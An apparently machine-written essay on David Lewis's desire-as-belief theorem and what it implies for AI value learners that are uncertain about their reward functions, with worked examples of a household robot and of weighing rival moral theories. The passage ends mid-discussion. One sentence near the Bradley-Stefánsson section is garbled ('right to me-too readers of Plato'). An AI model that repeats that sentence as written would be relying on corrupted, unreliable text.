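# What Lewis's desire-as-belief theorem implies for AI agents uncertain about their own objectives

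## Lewis's theorem and the agents it seems to threaten

The desire-as-belief theorem is a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of how a rational agent's beliefs and desires guide its choices. The American philosopher David Lewis proved it in two papers, *Desire as belief* (1988) and *Desire as belief II* (1996). He showed that, outside some trivial cases, an agent who learns from evidence in the standard way cannot want each thing exactly as strongly as it believes that thing to be good.

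Lewis was writing about human motivation, but artificial intelligence researchers have since proposed machines that look at first like the agents he proved impossible. These machines, called *value learners*, start with several candidate goals and a degree of belief in each, and what they pursue changes as they get evidence about which goal is right. Lewis died in 2001, ten years before the term appeared, so applying his theorem to value learners extends his argument to a case he never considered.

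### Credence, desirability and learning

Lewis worked within the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. It has three parts, which a football match can illustrate.

A supporter has a ticket for a match on Saturday. She doesn't know whether the day will be dry, and the referee may call the match off if the pitch is too wet. Her *credence* in a proposition, written C, is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1. She gives credence 0.6 to a dry day with the match on, 0.2 to a wet day with the match on, and 0.2 to a wet day with the match off. Her credence in a dry day is therefore 0.6.

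*Desirability*, written V, measures how much she wants a proposition to be true. In Jeffrey's theory it is an average over the different ways the proposition could come true, and the weights are conditional credences, meaning how likely each way is given that the proposition is true:

V(A) = the sum, over the possibilities S, of C(S given A) × V(A and S)

Suppose a dry match is worth 10 to her, a wet match 2, and no match 0. Her credence that the match is on is 0.8, and her credence that it is on and the day is dry is 0.6, so C(dry given match on) is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The desirability of the match going ahead is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. Her plain credence of 0.6 in a dry day would be the wrong one to use, because the match going ahead is itself a sign of decent weather. More generally, the thing one wants can be evidence about how good it will turn out to be.

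Then she learns by text message that the match is on. *Conditionalization* is the rule that she should replace each credence with its earlier value conditional on what she has learned. Her credence in a wet day with no match drops to zero, those in the other two cases scale up in proportion, and her credence in a dry day rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Her desirability for the match going ahead stays at 8, because she had already averaged over only the cases in which it goes ahead, and the news doesn't change the weights in that average.

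### The thesis Lewis wanted to refute

Lewis opens his first paper with a hiring decision. Your department must choose between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is unfriendly but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis's imagined opponent says that belief has defeated desire here. Lewis replies that desires can be cold as well as warm, and that a joyless desire to hire the best candidate is still a desire.

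*Desire-as-belief* turns the opponent's view into an equation. For any proposition A, let A° be the *goodness proposition* for A, the proposition that A is good. (Lewis called it "A-halo".) The thesis is that for every A and every rational agent,

V(A) = C(A°)

In the 1988 paper, the desire-as-belief thesis is that a rational person desires a thing just to the extent that he believes it would be good. Lewis's 1996 wording, which *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) quotes in full, is stricter about what must stay fixed. It says that a single function assigns to each proposition A a proposition A°, that A would be good, such that necessarily, for any credence distribution, the agent's desire for A equals his credence in A°. So A° must remain the same proposition when the agent's credences change.

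Lewis wanted the equation to fail because he was a Humean about motivation. He held that we are moved entirely by desire and use belief only to work out how to get what we want. He thought desire-as-belief was an attractive way to deny this, and a proof against it would refute one kind of opponent, though he admitted there were others.

The equation involves two simplifications. Credences run from 0 to 1, so desirabilities have to fit on the same scale, and the supporter's 8 out of 10 would become 0.8. Goodness also has only two grades, good and not good. The equation leaves open what goodness consists in. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that A° could just as well be the proposition that A would satisfy some agent's desires, and the proof would still apply. A designer who distrusts all talk of objective goodness, and wants only a system that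 does what its user would like, therefore can't avoid the theorem on that ground alone.

### The proof

The 1996 proof is the shorter of the two. It needs one further premise, *Invariance*: learning A does not change how desirable A is. The supporter's 8 staying at 8 was an instance. Write V′ and C′ for the agent's desirability and credence after learning that A is true. Then:

1. V(A) = C(A°), by desire-as-belief before learning.
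2. V′(A) = C′(A°), by desire-as-belief after learning.
3. C′(A°) = C(A° given A), by conditionalization.
4. V′(A) = V(A), by Invariance.

Chaining these together gives C(A° given A) = C(A°). This is *Independence*, the condition that A is no evidence about its own goodness.

There is no contradiction yet. Many agents satisfy Independence about many things at a given moment, but ordinary learning makes it fail.

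Let A be the proposition that the town council builds a bypass, and A° the proposition that building it would be good. A resident has no idea whether either is true, so she gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. Then someone who knows the council well tells her that the only schemes it drops are good ones. If she trusts him, she learns "A or A°", meaning that the council builds the bypass or building it would be good. Conditionalizing on this rules out the case where both are false and raises her credence in each of the other three to 1/3.

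| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| A true, A good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A true, A not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, A good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, A not good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **C(A°)** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C(A° given A)** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before the tip, Independence holds, since both of the bottom figures are 1/2. Afterwards they are 2/3 and 1/2.

By desire-as-belief, she now wants the bypass to degree 2/3. The council then votes to build it. When she conditionalizes on the vote, her credence that the bypass is good falls to 1/2, because the cynic had given her a reason to think well only of schemes the council drops. Desire-as-belief now puts her desire at 1/2, but Invariance requires it to stay at 2/3. She cannot satisfy both, and the conflict arose because she believed a perfectly intelligible piece of gossip.

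The argument does not require credence to be spread evenly. Learning "A or A°" always divides the old credence in A° by the old credence in "A or A°", which raises it, while the proportion of the A cases that are good does not change. Bradley and Stefánsson require only that the agent be uncertain about both A and A° and give some credence to the case in which both are false. An agent that fails these conditions can satisfy desire-as-belief, but only because it has almost nothing left to be uncertain about.

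Hájek and Pettit think we cannot settle for desires that only roughly match beliefs about the good, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose the resident starts with credence 0.1 in A and 0.1 in A°, and the two are independent. Her credence in "A or A°" is then 0.19. If she learns that "A or A°" is true, her credence in A° rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, while her credence in A° given A stays at 0.1, which is too large a gap to count as a rough match.

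Other evidence can also make the resident's credence in A° differ from her credence in A° given A. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) uses the example of learning that A and A° are not both true, as when a council builds only bad schemes. If the resident starts from the same four equally likely cases, the first credence falls to 1/3 and the second to zero.

Lewis's original 1988 proof, which he later thought needlessly complicated, used a more general rule of learning called Jeffrey conditionalization. This rule covers evidence that shifts an agent's credences without making it certain of anything, such as a glimpse of cloth by candlelight. As the strength of such evidence varies, the credence in A° changes linearly. The desirability of A changes as a ratio of two linear functions, because Jeffrey's formula for desirability divides by the credence in A. Except in trivial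 cases, the two therefore do not stay equal.

### Disputes over the premises

At least one of the four steps must be rejected, and Lewis was clear that it would not be conditionalization. Not everyone agrees that it must therefore be desire-as-belief.

Critics have objected most to Invariance. Lewis's argument for it began with the most specific possibilities, which settle every fact, including every fact about what is good. He said the value of such a possibility depends on the hypothesis about goodness built into it, not on the agent's own opinions. His example was a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer it forever. He valued that world highly, by its own standard of goodness, but gave it negligible credence. If learning never changes the value of the most specific possibilities, then learning A cannot change the average value of the possibilities in which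 A is true.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject this. On the usual reading of Jeffrey, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and old news is neither welcome nor unwelcome. Before the text message, the supporter's overall prospects were worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4. Learning that the match was on raised that to 8, a gain of 1.6. Once she knows this, hearing it again is worth nothing. On this measure, the desirability of A falls to zero whenever the agent becomes certain of A, so Invariance is false. They also doubt that Lewis's most fine-grained possibilities exist, since each would have to specify how good it is.

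As an account of human wanting this seems right to me-too readers of Plato, whose Socrates held that nobody desires what he already has.

 

A machine's designer, by contrast, chooses the scale. If the designer assigns fixed numbers to complete courses of events and never resets the zero, Invariance holds for that machine by Jeffrey's formula alone.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts Invariance for the sake of argument and disputes the table. Let H be the proposition that something good obtains. H is trivially good and its negation trivially not, so desire-as-belief gives them desirabilities of 1 and 0. Campbell puts these values into Jeffrey's averaging rule and derives that C(A°) must equal C(H given A). If so, A° is already conditional on A, so learning A cannot change the credence in it. Independence then holds automatically, and Lewis was wrong to draw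 A and A° as regions that could overlap in any way.

Campbell acknowledges an awkward consequence. Lewis argued in the 1970s that no systematic rule can produce propositions whose credences always match conditional credences. If that result stands, the A° that Campbell needs does not exist, and desire-as-belief fails for another reason. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that the older result is disputed. Either way, the escape looks unpromising for value learners, because a hypothesis such as "the user wants the papers kept" is an ordinary proposition with a fixed content, and it can overlap with the machine's acts in all the ways the table allows.

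Byrne and Hájek offer two more replies to Lewis in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997). One is to adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause rather than by what they indicate. The other is to say that Lewis refuted the thesis only for hyper-idealized agents. The second reply helps defend the thesis for human beings, but it is much less helpful to engineers trying to build agents close to that ideal.

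I find Bradley and List's summary of the dispute the most useful. They reduce it to three claims that cannot all be true: desire always matches belief about the good, learning that something is true never changes the desire for it, and whether something is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is good.

 

Lewis gave up the first of these. Bradley and List show that one can instead give up the third, by keeping factual and evaluative propositions strictly separate and making credences about them independent. Where the two are correlated, one can give up the second.

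### Machines that learn what to want

One reason to leave a machine unsure of its objective is that people are bad at writing objectives down. *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that nobody is likely to produce a good explicit utility function for a system to maximize just by thinking hard, since even small errors can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis from a vast number, so perhaps the system could learn the function from human behaviour instead. The approach is called "ambitious" because a system that knew what people cared about could do better than they do by their own standards, whereas a system that imitated them could at best match them.

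*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that nobody has a precise account of the target, "human values", and that the common remedy of defining them as preferences raises other problems, such as how to combine many people's preferences.

Daniel Dewey defined value learners in his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. He was worried about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much of a reward signal as it can. A very capable system of that kind would pursue the signal instead of what its makers care about. Dewey's alternative is an agent with a pool of possible utility functions, each assigned a probability that depends on what the agent has observed and done. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility across the pool. Its designers must still specify what counts as evidence about the right function.

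The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers that with the assistance approach, which he presented to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its main source of information about them.

In this literature, a *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each complete course of events, or *history*. A value learner has credences over several reward functions and acts on the expectation over them. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to tidy the papers on a desk. On one candidate reward function, the owner wants them tidied, and tidying scores 10. On the other, the owner wants them left alone, and tidying scores −5. Leaving them scores 0 on both. With credence 0.6 in the first function, the robot values tidying at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so it starts to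 tidy.

The owner comes in and puts a pile back where it was. Suppose the robot's model of people gives this action a probability of 0.1 if the owner wants the desk tidied and 0.9 if not. Conditionalizing on it lowers the robot's credence in the first reward function from 0.6 to 1/7. Tidying is now worth about −2.9, so the robot stops. Its preference has changed because its belief about what the owner wants has changed, even though both reward functions are the same as before.

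Here the evidence was a correction, but it could also have been a choice the owner made (keeping last month's papers in a heap) or an answer to a question. To learn about the reward function from any of these, an agent must assume something about how people behave when they want a thing, including how often they get it wrong. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter proposes first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, then learning their full values from those lives. The essay's author replies that this treats people as fallible about everything except that first question, and the commenter concedes that he is probably mistaken about that question too. Another commenter objects that many different goals fit the same behaviour, so data alone will not show which goal a person has.

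The robot therefore resembles Lewis's agent. It assigns credences to propositions about what is good, where "good" means only what its owner would like. It updates those credences by conditionalizing, and its desires follow its beliefs. Hájek and Pettit describe an agent committed to desire-as-belief as "epistemically paralysed", since it cannot revise its opinions by the Bayesian rules without breaking its commitment. Such paralysis would defeat the purpose of a machine built to revise its opinions about what to want.

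The resemblance may be superficial. The robot averages over numerical values, whereas Lewis's agent classes things only as good or not good, and Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a thesis about expected goodness is consistent with decision theory. The robot can also act in ways that affect what it later learns, which Lewis's proof doesn't address. But value learners let their beliefs about what is good shape their preferences, and Lewis proved that at least one way of doing this is incoherent, which raises the question of whether his theorem rules them out.

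## Writing the agent's values as an expectation

Whether Lewis's theorem applies to the household robot depends on what the robot's desirabilities are averages of. Requiring a desirability to match a single credence leads to a contradiction, but averaging scores does not, even though the two sound similar and agree on many propositions.

### Pairs of histories and reward functions

To state the robot's procedure exactly, put the uncertainty about values inside the possibilities themselves. Let a possible world be a pair (h, R), where h is a complete history and R is the reward function that is in fact the right one. The pair is worth R(h), the number that R assigns to h. The robot has credences over pairs, and

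V(A) = the sum, over all pairs (h, R) in which A is true, of C(h, R given A) × R(h)

With only two histories, one where the robot tidies the desk and one where it leaves the papers alone, there are four pairs:

| | Owner wants the desk tidied | Owner wants it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot tidies** | 10 | −5 |
| **Robot leaves the papers** | 0 | 0 |

If the robot's credence that the owner wants the desk tidied is 0.6 whether it tidies the desk or leaves it, tidying is worth 4 and leaving is worth 0, as before. If its own act were evidence about what the owner wants, the weights would differ between tidying and leaving. Adding the values also assumes that a point on one reward function is worth the same as a point on another, which needs its own defence.

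This is an ordinary agent of Jeffrey's kind. Suppose we divide A into parts and call one of them S. For any pair h, R inside S, C(h, R given A) equals C(S given A) × C(h, R given A and S). Substituting this into the formula and grouping the pairs by part gives Jeffrey's averaging rule.

The robot can also conditionalize, because the formula uses whatever credences the robot has at the time. It satisfies Invariance for the same reason the football supporter does: learning A doesn't change the weights in the average, and the numbers R(h) are fixed. When the robot becomes certain that it will tidy, tidying is still worth 4. Seeing the owner put the pile back lowers that value to about −2.9, but Invariance doesn't apply in that case because the robot has learned something other than that it will tidy.

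So the robot keeps two of Lewis's premises, and desire-as-belief has to fail for it. Cutting the scale down to two levels, with every pair worth either 1 or 0, shows where. Let G be the proposition that things go well, meaning that the true pair is one of those worth 1. The sum then reduces to

V(A) = C(G given A)

In the bypass example, we can assume that if the council builds the bypass, things go well exactly when building it was good. The resident's desire for the bypass is then C(A° given A), which was 1/2 before the gossip, after it, and after the council voted. Her credence that the bypass would be good, C(A°), rose to 2/3 when she heard the gossip, but the whole rise came from cases in which the council drops the scheme, and those cases don't affect how well things go if the council builds it. V(A) and C(A°) are equal only while Independence holds. An agent that averages in this way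 can believe the gossip without changing its desire for the bypass.

### What the learner gives up

A value learner gives up the first of Bradley and List's three incompatible claims, as Lewis did. Bradley and List don't discuss machines, so the last row here extends their scheme to them.

| | Desire always equals credence in goodness | Learning A never changes the desire for A | A and its goodness are sometimes correlated |
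|---|---|---|---|
| Humeans such as Lewis | drop | keep | keep |
| Defenders of desire-as-belief who keep facts and values apart | keep | keep | drop |
| Defenders of desire-as-belief who allow correlations | keep | drop | keep |
| A value learner | drop | keep | keep |

The value learner's preferences follow its beliefs about what is good more closely than any person's do, so it may seem strange to group it with Lewis. An approach that keeps facts and values apart seems to fit it better. Bradley and List do this with a construction very close to the pairs above, in which each world pairs a factual state, which settles all the physical facts, with an evaluative state, which settles what is good.

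Bradley and List then require the credence in each pair of a factual and an evaluative state to equal the credence in the factual state multiplied by the credence in the evaluative state. Under that condition, no factual discovery can change any credence about what is good. One can then define the desire for a factual proposition as the credence that it is good, and both desire-as-belief and Invariance continue to hold however many facts the agent learns. They need only one non-trivial case to show that Lewis overstated his result, and they don't claim that people can always keep their credences about facts and values independent in this way.

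Under this condition, a value learner could learn nothing about its values from anything its owner did. The condition applies to the owner putting the pile back, which is a factual event. By the robot's model of people, its credence that the owner wants the desk tidied and puts the pile back is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Its credence that the owner puts the pile back at all is 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, so the product rule would require the first credence to be 0.6 × 0.42, or about 0.25. A robot that obeyed the rule would have perfectly coherent values, but its credence that the owner wants the desk tidied would stay at 0.6 after this correction and every later one.

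One objection to the pairs is that, on some theories of ethics, the physical facts settle the evaluative ones, so the two halves of a pair can't vary freely. Bradley and List reply that someone who doesn't know the correct theory can still treat many combinations as possible. The objection is easier to answer for the robot. Facts about the owner, which are part of the history, presumably settle what the owner wants. The robot can give zero credence to any pair whose halves don't match, because the formula for V(A) doesn't require every combination to be possible.

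Bradley and List also give an example that seems to count against Invariance, but a reward table can account for it without giving up Invariance. An athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump will hope that the decathlon's scoring favours jumpers. If she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might hope for the opposite. Bradley and List conclude that her evaluations of worlds shift with her beliefs. But in a reward table, each complete pair of a performance and a scoring rule keeps its value throughout. Only the desirability of "the scoring favours jumpers" changes, because that proposition leaves her performance open and its desirability has to be an average over the possible performances.

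If the robot is certain to tidy, then "the owner wants the desk tidied" has desirability 10 for it, and "the owner wants the desk left alone" has desirability −5. So a value learner of this sort can prefer some answers about its objective to others. This does no harm as long as it cannot affect which answer is true.

### Why two grades of goodness are too few

Broome had offered an expectation in place of Lewis's equation in 1991. Sort the possible worlds by how good they are, and let G with subscript i be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. *Desire-as-expectation* is the thesis that a rational agent desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness:

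V(A) = the sum, over all degrees i, of i × C(Gᵢ given A)

Given that the robot tidies, it has credence 0.6 that the world is good to degree 10 and 0.4 that it is good to degree −5, so the expected degree is again 4. Grouping the pairs by score turns the pair formula into this one. Bradley and Stefánsson show that desire-as-expectation follows from Jeffrey's rule alone. Every world in Gᵢ is worth i, so the desirability of "A and Gᵢ" must also be i. By Jeffrey's rule, the desirability of A is then the average of the degrees, each weighted by the agent's credence in Gᵢ given A.

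Broome thought both sides of Lewis's dispute should accept the thesis. They would still disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans would say its goodness comes from people's desires, and their opponents would deny that it comes from desires at all. An engineer can also leave this question open, because the arithmetic is the same whether the candidate reward functions describe what an owner wants or are rival moral theories.

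A designer needs to allow more than two degrees of goodness from the start. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a sailing trip on which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and are about to drown. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. With only two degrees, desire-as-belief then requires your credence that saving both would be good to be about twice your credence that saving Ann would be good, which is impossible because the latter is already close to 1 and no credence can exceed 1.

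Someone who wants to keep the equation could insist that your credence that saving Ann would be good should be below 1/2. You would then be less sure that it would be good to save your friend than that a coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, the limit drops to 1/6. They could instead say that saving both is only slightly better. If your credence is 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be, saving both is about 5 per cent more desirable. Yet after pulling Ann out, most people would still take serious risks to reach Bob, and it's hard to see what is irrational about that.

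A more technical objection is that "twice as desirable" means nothing because desirability has no natural zero. Bradley and Stefánsson call this half right. In general the zero is a matter of choice, but desire-as-belief fixes it by putting the certainly bad at 0 and the certainly good at 1. On that scale, saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. They add that moving to causal decision theory, as Byrne and Hájek suggested, doesn't help, because the consequences of saving both are also about twice as valuable as those of saving Ann.

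Desire-as-expectation can represent this case. Suppose the outcome in which both drown scores 0, Ann's rescue alone scores 5 and the double rescue scores 10. You can be certain of all three scores and still want the double rescue twice as much as Ann's rescue alone.

Suppose a rescue robot can grade outcomes only as good or not good. If saving Ann alone counts as good, the robot gains nothing by going back for Bob. If it counts as not good, the robot has no reason to save Ann when Bob is out of reach. Saving Ann alone can have an intermediate value only if the robot is unsure whether it is good. But then any evidence that convinced the robot it is good would also remove the reason to go back for Bob.

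The equation can also overvalue an option. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, imagine a box that very probably contains something just good enough to be worth having, such as a pair of socks, but might contain a deadly python. Suppose the socks have value 1 and credence 0.95, and the python has value −100 and credence 0.05. The expected value of getting the box is then about −4, but a machine that acted on its 0.95 credence that getting the box is good would open it.

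### Where the zero sits

Bradley and Stefánsson's case against Invariance turns on the *tautology*, a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "the match goes ahead or it doesn't". By Jeffrey's rule its desirability is

V(tautology) = V(B) × C(B) + V(not B) × C(not B)

for any B. Jeffrey held this quantity constant, normally at zero. As the agent grows more certain of B, the second term shrinks away, so V(B) approaches the constant and reaches it when the agent is certain.

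With a reward table, the value of the tautology isn't constant. It is the average over every pair, or how well the agent expects things to go overall, so it rises with good news, as the football supporter's did from 6.4 to 8.

Bradley and Stefánsson mention that one could let the tautology's value vary, but they call this a non-standard interpretation of Jeffrey and set it aside. Other philosophers treat it as standard. Russell and Hawthorne take the tautology's value to be how desirable you expect reality to be on your present information, and they define the new desirability of B, after learning A, as the old desirability of "A and B". Invariance follows by substituting A for B. Stefánsson argues against Invariance in a 2014 paper, *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, but acknowledges that Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce both accept a thesis in their books that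 implies it.

Who is right makes no difference to the choice between acts, because holding the tautology at zero amounts to subtracting the same number from every desirability, which preserves the ranking. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves stress that the order of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed while the numbers change. But who is right makes a large difference to what the agent's hypotheses mean. With the tautology at zero, the supporter initially assigns 3.6 to a dry match, −4.4 to a wet match and −6.4 to no match. After the text message, the supporter assigns 2 to a dry match and −6 to a wet one, so "the world is good to degree 3.6" no longer describes any of the dry-match worlds.

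Bradley and Stefánsson accept this and conclude that statements about degrees of goodness must be *indexical*, meaning that their content depends on the agent's state, as the content of "I am hungry" depends on the speaker. Hájek and Pettit had already proposed indexical goodness as a loophole in Lewis's proof, which requires a fixed A°. Lewis saw the loophole and thought it made the anti-Humean's victory too easy.

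Treating goodness as indexical may be a respectable position about the word "good", but it would cause problems in a machine. "The owner wants the papers kept" is useful to the robot because it is about the owner, and evidence about the owner can count for or against it. If its content changed whenever the robot's credences did, the engineers could no longer say what the robot had learned. With a fixed reward table, the proposition that the world is good to degree 10 picks out the same pairs before and after any evidence, so the designer can have desire-as-expectation, conditionalization and Invariance together without making goodness indexical.

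### What Lewis allowed

Lewis himself left room for agents like this. In the 1996 paper, as Hájek and Pettit quote it, he restates desire-as-belief as a pair of equations. One is Independence. The other is *desire as conditional belief*:

V(A) = C(A° given A)

The proof does its damage through Independence, and an agent can satisfy the other equation without it. According to Campbell, the philosopher Huw Price had put forward desire as conditional belief in 1989 as a view that Lewis's argument could not refute. Lewis's answer was that it comes to the same thing as a thesis he called *desire by necessity*:

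V(A) = C(G given A)

Here G is the proposition that something objectively good happens, and it is the same for every rational agent. Lewis called desire by necessity a "comparatively simple and unproblematic version" of anti-Humeanism and did not try to refute it, complaining only that it was the wrong kind. Campbell reconstructs his reason as follows. Humeans hold that beliefs don't fix desires, and also that two rational agents with the same starting credences and the same evidence can want different things. Desire by necessity contradicts both claims. Lewis was looking for a view that contradicted only the first, and desire-as-belief was supposed to be that view.

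When the robot's scores are limited to 1 and 0, its formula becomes the equation for desire by necessity. So if a value learner has a place in Lewis's scheme, it is among the agents who always want one fixed thing. Both before and after the owner comes in, the robot wants a history that scores well by whichever reward function is right.

*Supposition and Choice* takes from Jeffrey a distinction between two kinds of change in desirability. A proposition's desirability depends on the agent's credences and on the values it gives to complete worlds, so a change can be *doxastic*, coming from the credences, or *valuational*, coming from the values of the worlds. The fall from 4 to −2.9 was entirely doxastic. A valuational change would require someone to alter the 10 in the table. The robot learns what would satisfy a want that its designers gave it, so it is a little misleading to say that it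 learns what to want.

One drawback of a fixed aim is that if the designers leave the right reward function off the list of candidates, the agent can never learn it from evidence, because conditionalization never raises a credence of zero.

The match with Lewis is also looser than the shared equation suggests. His G is one objective good for all rational agents. Campbell points out that the equation alone can equally mean that for each agent there is some G, possibly a different one for each. A value learner needs only this weaker reading, since two manufacturers may install different tables. Within one product line, the stronger reading holds. Two robots with the same table, the same starting credences and the same evidence must assign the same desirabilities, so engineers can compare them and, if they disagree, conclude that one has a fault.

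### A triviality result for desire by necessity

Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, reports that this thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. He treats it as the same thesis as Broome's desire-as-expectation, so the result is meant to cover the many-valued robot as well as the two-valued one.

The two theses are close, because the robot's expected score can be rewritten as its credence in a single proposition. If we rescale the robot's scores to run from 0 to 1, wanted tidying gets 1, unwanted tidying 0, and leaving the papers 1/3. If every world also contains a lottery that the robot wins with a chance equal to that world's score, and G is the proposition that it wins, then C(G given tidying) is 0.6 and C(G given leaving) is 1/3. These credences equal the expected scores, so the ranking hasn't changed.

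The theorem can't show that the design is incoherent, because the robot with its four pairs is a worked example that satisfies Jeffrey's rule, conditionalization, Invariance and desire-as-expectation all at once. The robot can satisfy them while unsure both of what it will do and of what its owner wants, so it isn't a trivial case by Lewis's standards. If Nissan-Rozen's proof is valid, the robot must either violate one of his three conditions or count as trivial in some wider sense.

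In his abstract he calls the conditions reasonable but doesn't name them, so it is an open question which one fails. Bradley and Stefánsson cite the paper for its discussion of what they call the Principal Moral Principle, on which the desirability of A, conditional on A's being good to degree i, is i. Russell and Hawthorne prove a triviality result for a close relative, which they call Exact Value. On this principle, if you learn that the value of A is x, your desirability for A should become x.

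Suppose one box holds ten dollars and another holds twenty, and you learn that you are getting both. Since you are certain of each, getting the first box is now worth exactly what the tautology is worth to you, and so is getting the second. The two values are therefore equal, but Exact Value requires them to be 10 and 20. It follows that nobody could ever get both boxes, which is absurd.

An agent whose reward is the money it ends up with violates Exact Value. Once it knows it has both boxes, "I get the first box" has a desirability of 30, and so does "I get the second". This is correct, because V(A) measures how well things go if A is true, not what A contributes. The agent does obey the corresponding principle about whole worlds. If it learns that the world is good to degree i, every proposition it still thinks possible has desirability i.

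Designers could easily write Exact Value into a system by accident. Suppose a user tells the robot that clearing the desk was worth 7. If the software stores 7 as the desirability of clearing the desk, it imposes Exact Value, which Russell and Hawthorne show to be untenable. If the software instead treats the remark as evidence about which reward function is right, and recalculates the desirability from the table, it avoids this problem.

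## Putting moral theories on one scale

The household robot adds points from one reward function to points from another, and the sum is meaningful only if both use the same unit. If the reward functions are hypotheses about what one owner wants, her behaviour may help a designer find that unit, but a common unit is much harder to specify when they are rival moral theories.

Philosophers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. They speak of an option's *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Each moral theory gives an option a value, and the option's *expected choiceworthiness* is

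EC(A) = the sum, over all theories T, of C(T) × (the value of A on T)

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) illustrates the rule with a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving to a malaria charity scores 1000 and giving to her family scores 10. She has credence 0.6 in a theory that puts family first, on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. Under this rule, she should give to the charity, even though she thinks the family-first theory is more likely to be right.

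Defenders of the rule see no reason to use a different decision theory for moral doubt than for any other doubt. People who don't expect to crash still wear seatbelts because a crash would be so bad, and the rule applies the same reasoning to ethics.

A simpler case shows how much depends on the units. On theory 1, option a is better than option b by 1 unit, and on theory 2, b is better than a by k units. With credence 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2,

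EC(a) − EC(b) = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × k

The difference is 0.2 when k is 1 and −0.6 when k is 3, changing sign at k = 1.5. The agent can't choose until somebody settles whether k is above or below 1.5.

### Evidence and the exchange rate

The theories don't determine k. A theory that ranks every option, and every gamble over options, fixes its numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Makins calls this the Scale Problem. The choice of zero doesn't matter here, because adding 100 to all of theory 2's numbers raises a and b equally. The choice of unit does matter, because doubling theory 2's numbers doubles k without changing any of the theory's rankings.

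The agent also cannot learn k by conditionalizing. Suppose a designer splits theory 2 into two hypotheses, one with k = 1 and the other with k = 3, and gives each a credence of 0.2. Both versions rank all acts and gambles alike, so no observation or thought experiment could be more likely on one than on the other, and their credences stay equal. Evidence may well raise the agent's total credence in theory 2, and if it reached 0.5, the agent's choice would flip at k = 1 instead of 1.5. But the agent will keep acting as if k were 2, the average of 1 and 3, because its designer gave the two hypotheses equal credence.

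A designer has more evidence for comparing hypotheses about an owner's wishes than for comparing moral theories. The designer can assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so an owner who undoes the robot's tidying every time probably minds it a lot. But a careful person with mild wishes may behave just like a careless person with strong ones. The data determine only the product of carefulness and strength of wishes, so the designer's assumption about carefulness sets the unit in which strength is measured.

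Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, notes that shared biology gives us some basis for comparing people's experiences. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, we can reasonably treat them as suffering about equally. Moral theories have no biology to compare, but Andrew Sepielli once suggested using blame instead. If two theories recommend the same blame for an act, they presumably give equal weight to the reasons against it. Hedden objects that theories can differ over blame because they disagree about something else, such as whether anyone has the kind of free will that would justify it.

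Even theories that count only happiness can be hard to compare. Totalism ranks worlds by total happiness and Averagism by average happiness. Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but cut average happiness from x to x/2. If we use the total and the average as the two theories' values, the policy gains 6 billion x on Totalism and loses x/2 on Averagism. The stakes differ by a factor of 12 billion, so the agent must adopt the policy unless its credence in Totalism is below about one in 12 billion, which Hedden finds crazy.

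Multiplying Averagism's numbers by 12 billion would balance the stakes in this case. But if the population could grow to 48 billion with the same drop in average happiness, the stakes would be three times as high under Totalism as under Averagism, and if it could grow only to 15 billion, they would be a quarter as high. Neither theory determines the point at which the higher stakes switch from one theory to the other, though, as Hedden says, it is natural that they should switch somewhere.

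Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that every theory should have the same amount at stake in every choice, with its best available option at the top of a common scale and its worst at the bottom. When there are only two options and the theories rank them differently, k is always 1. The agent then follows the theory it finds more probable, however bad the result is according to the other theory, which rules out the seatbelt reasoning.

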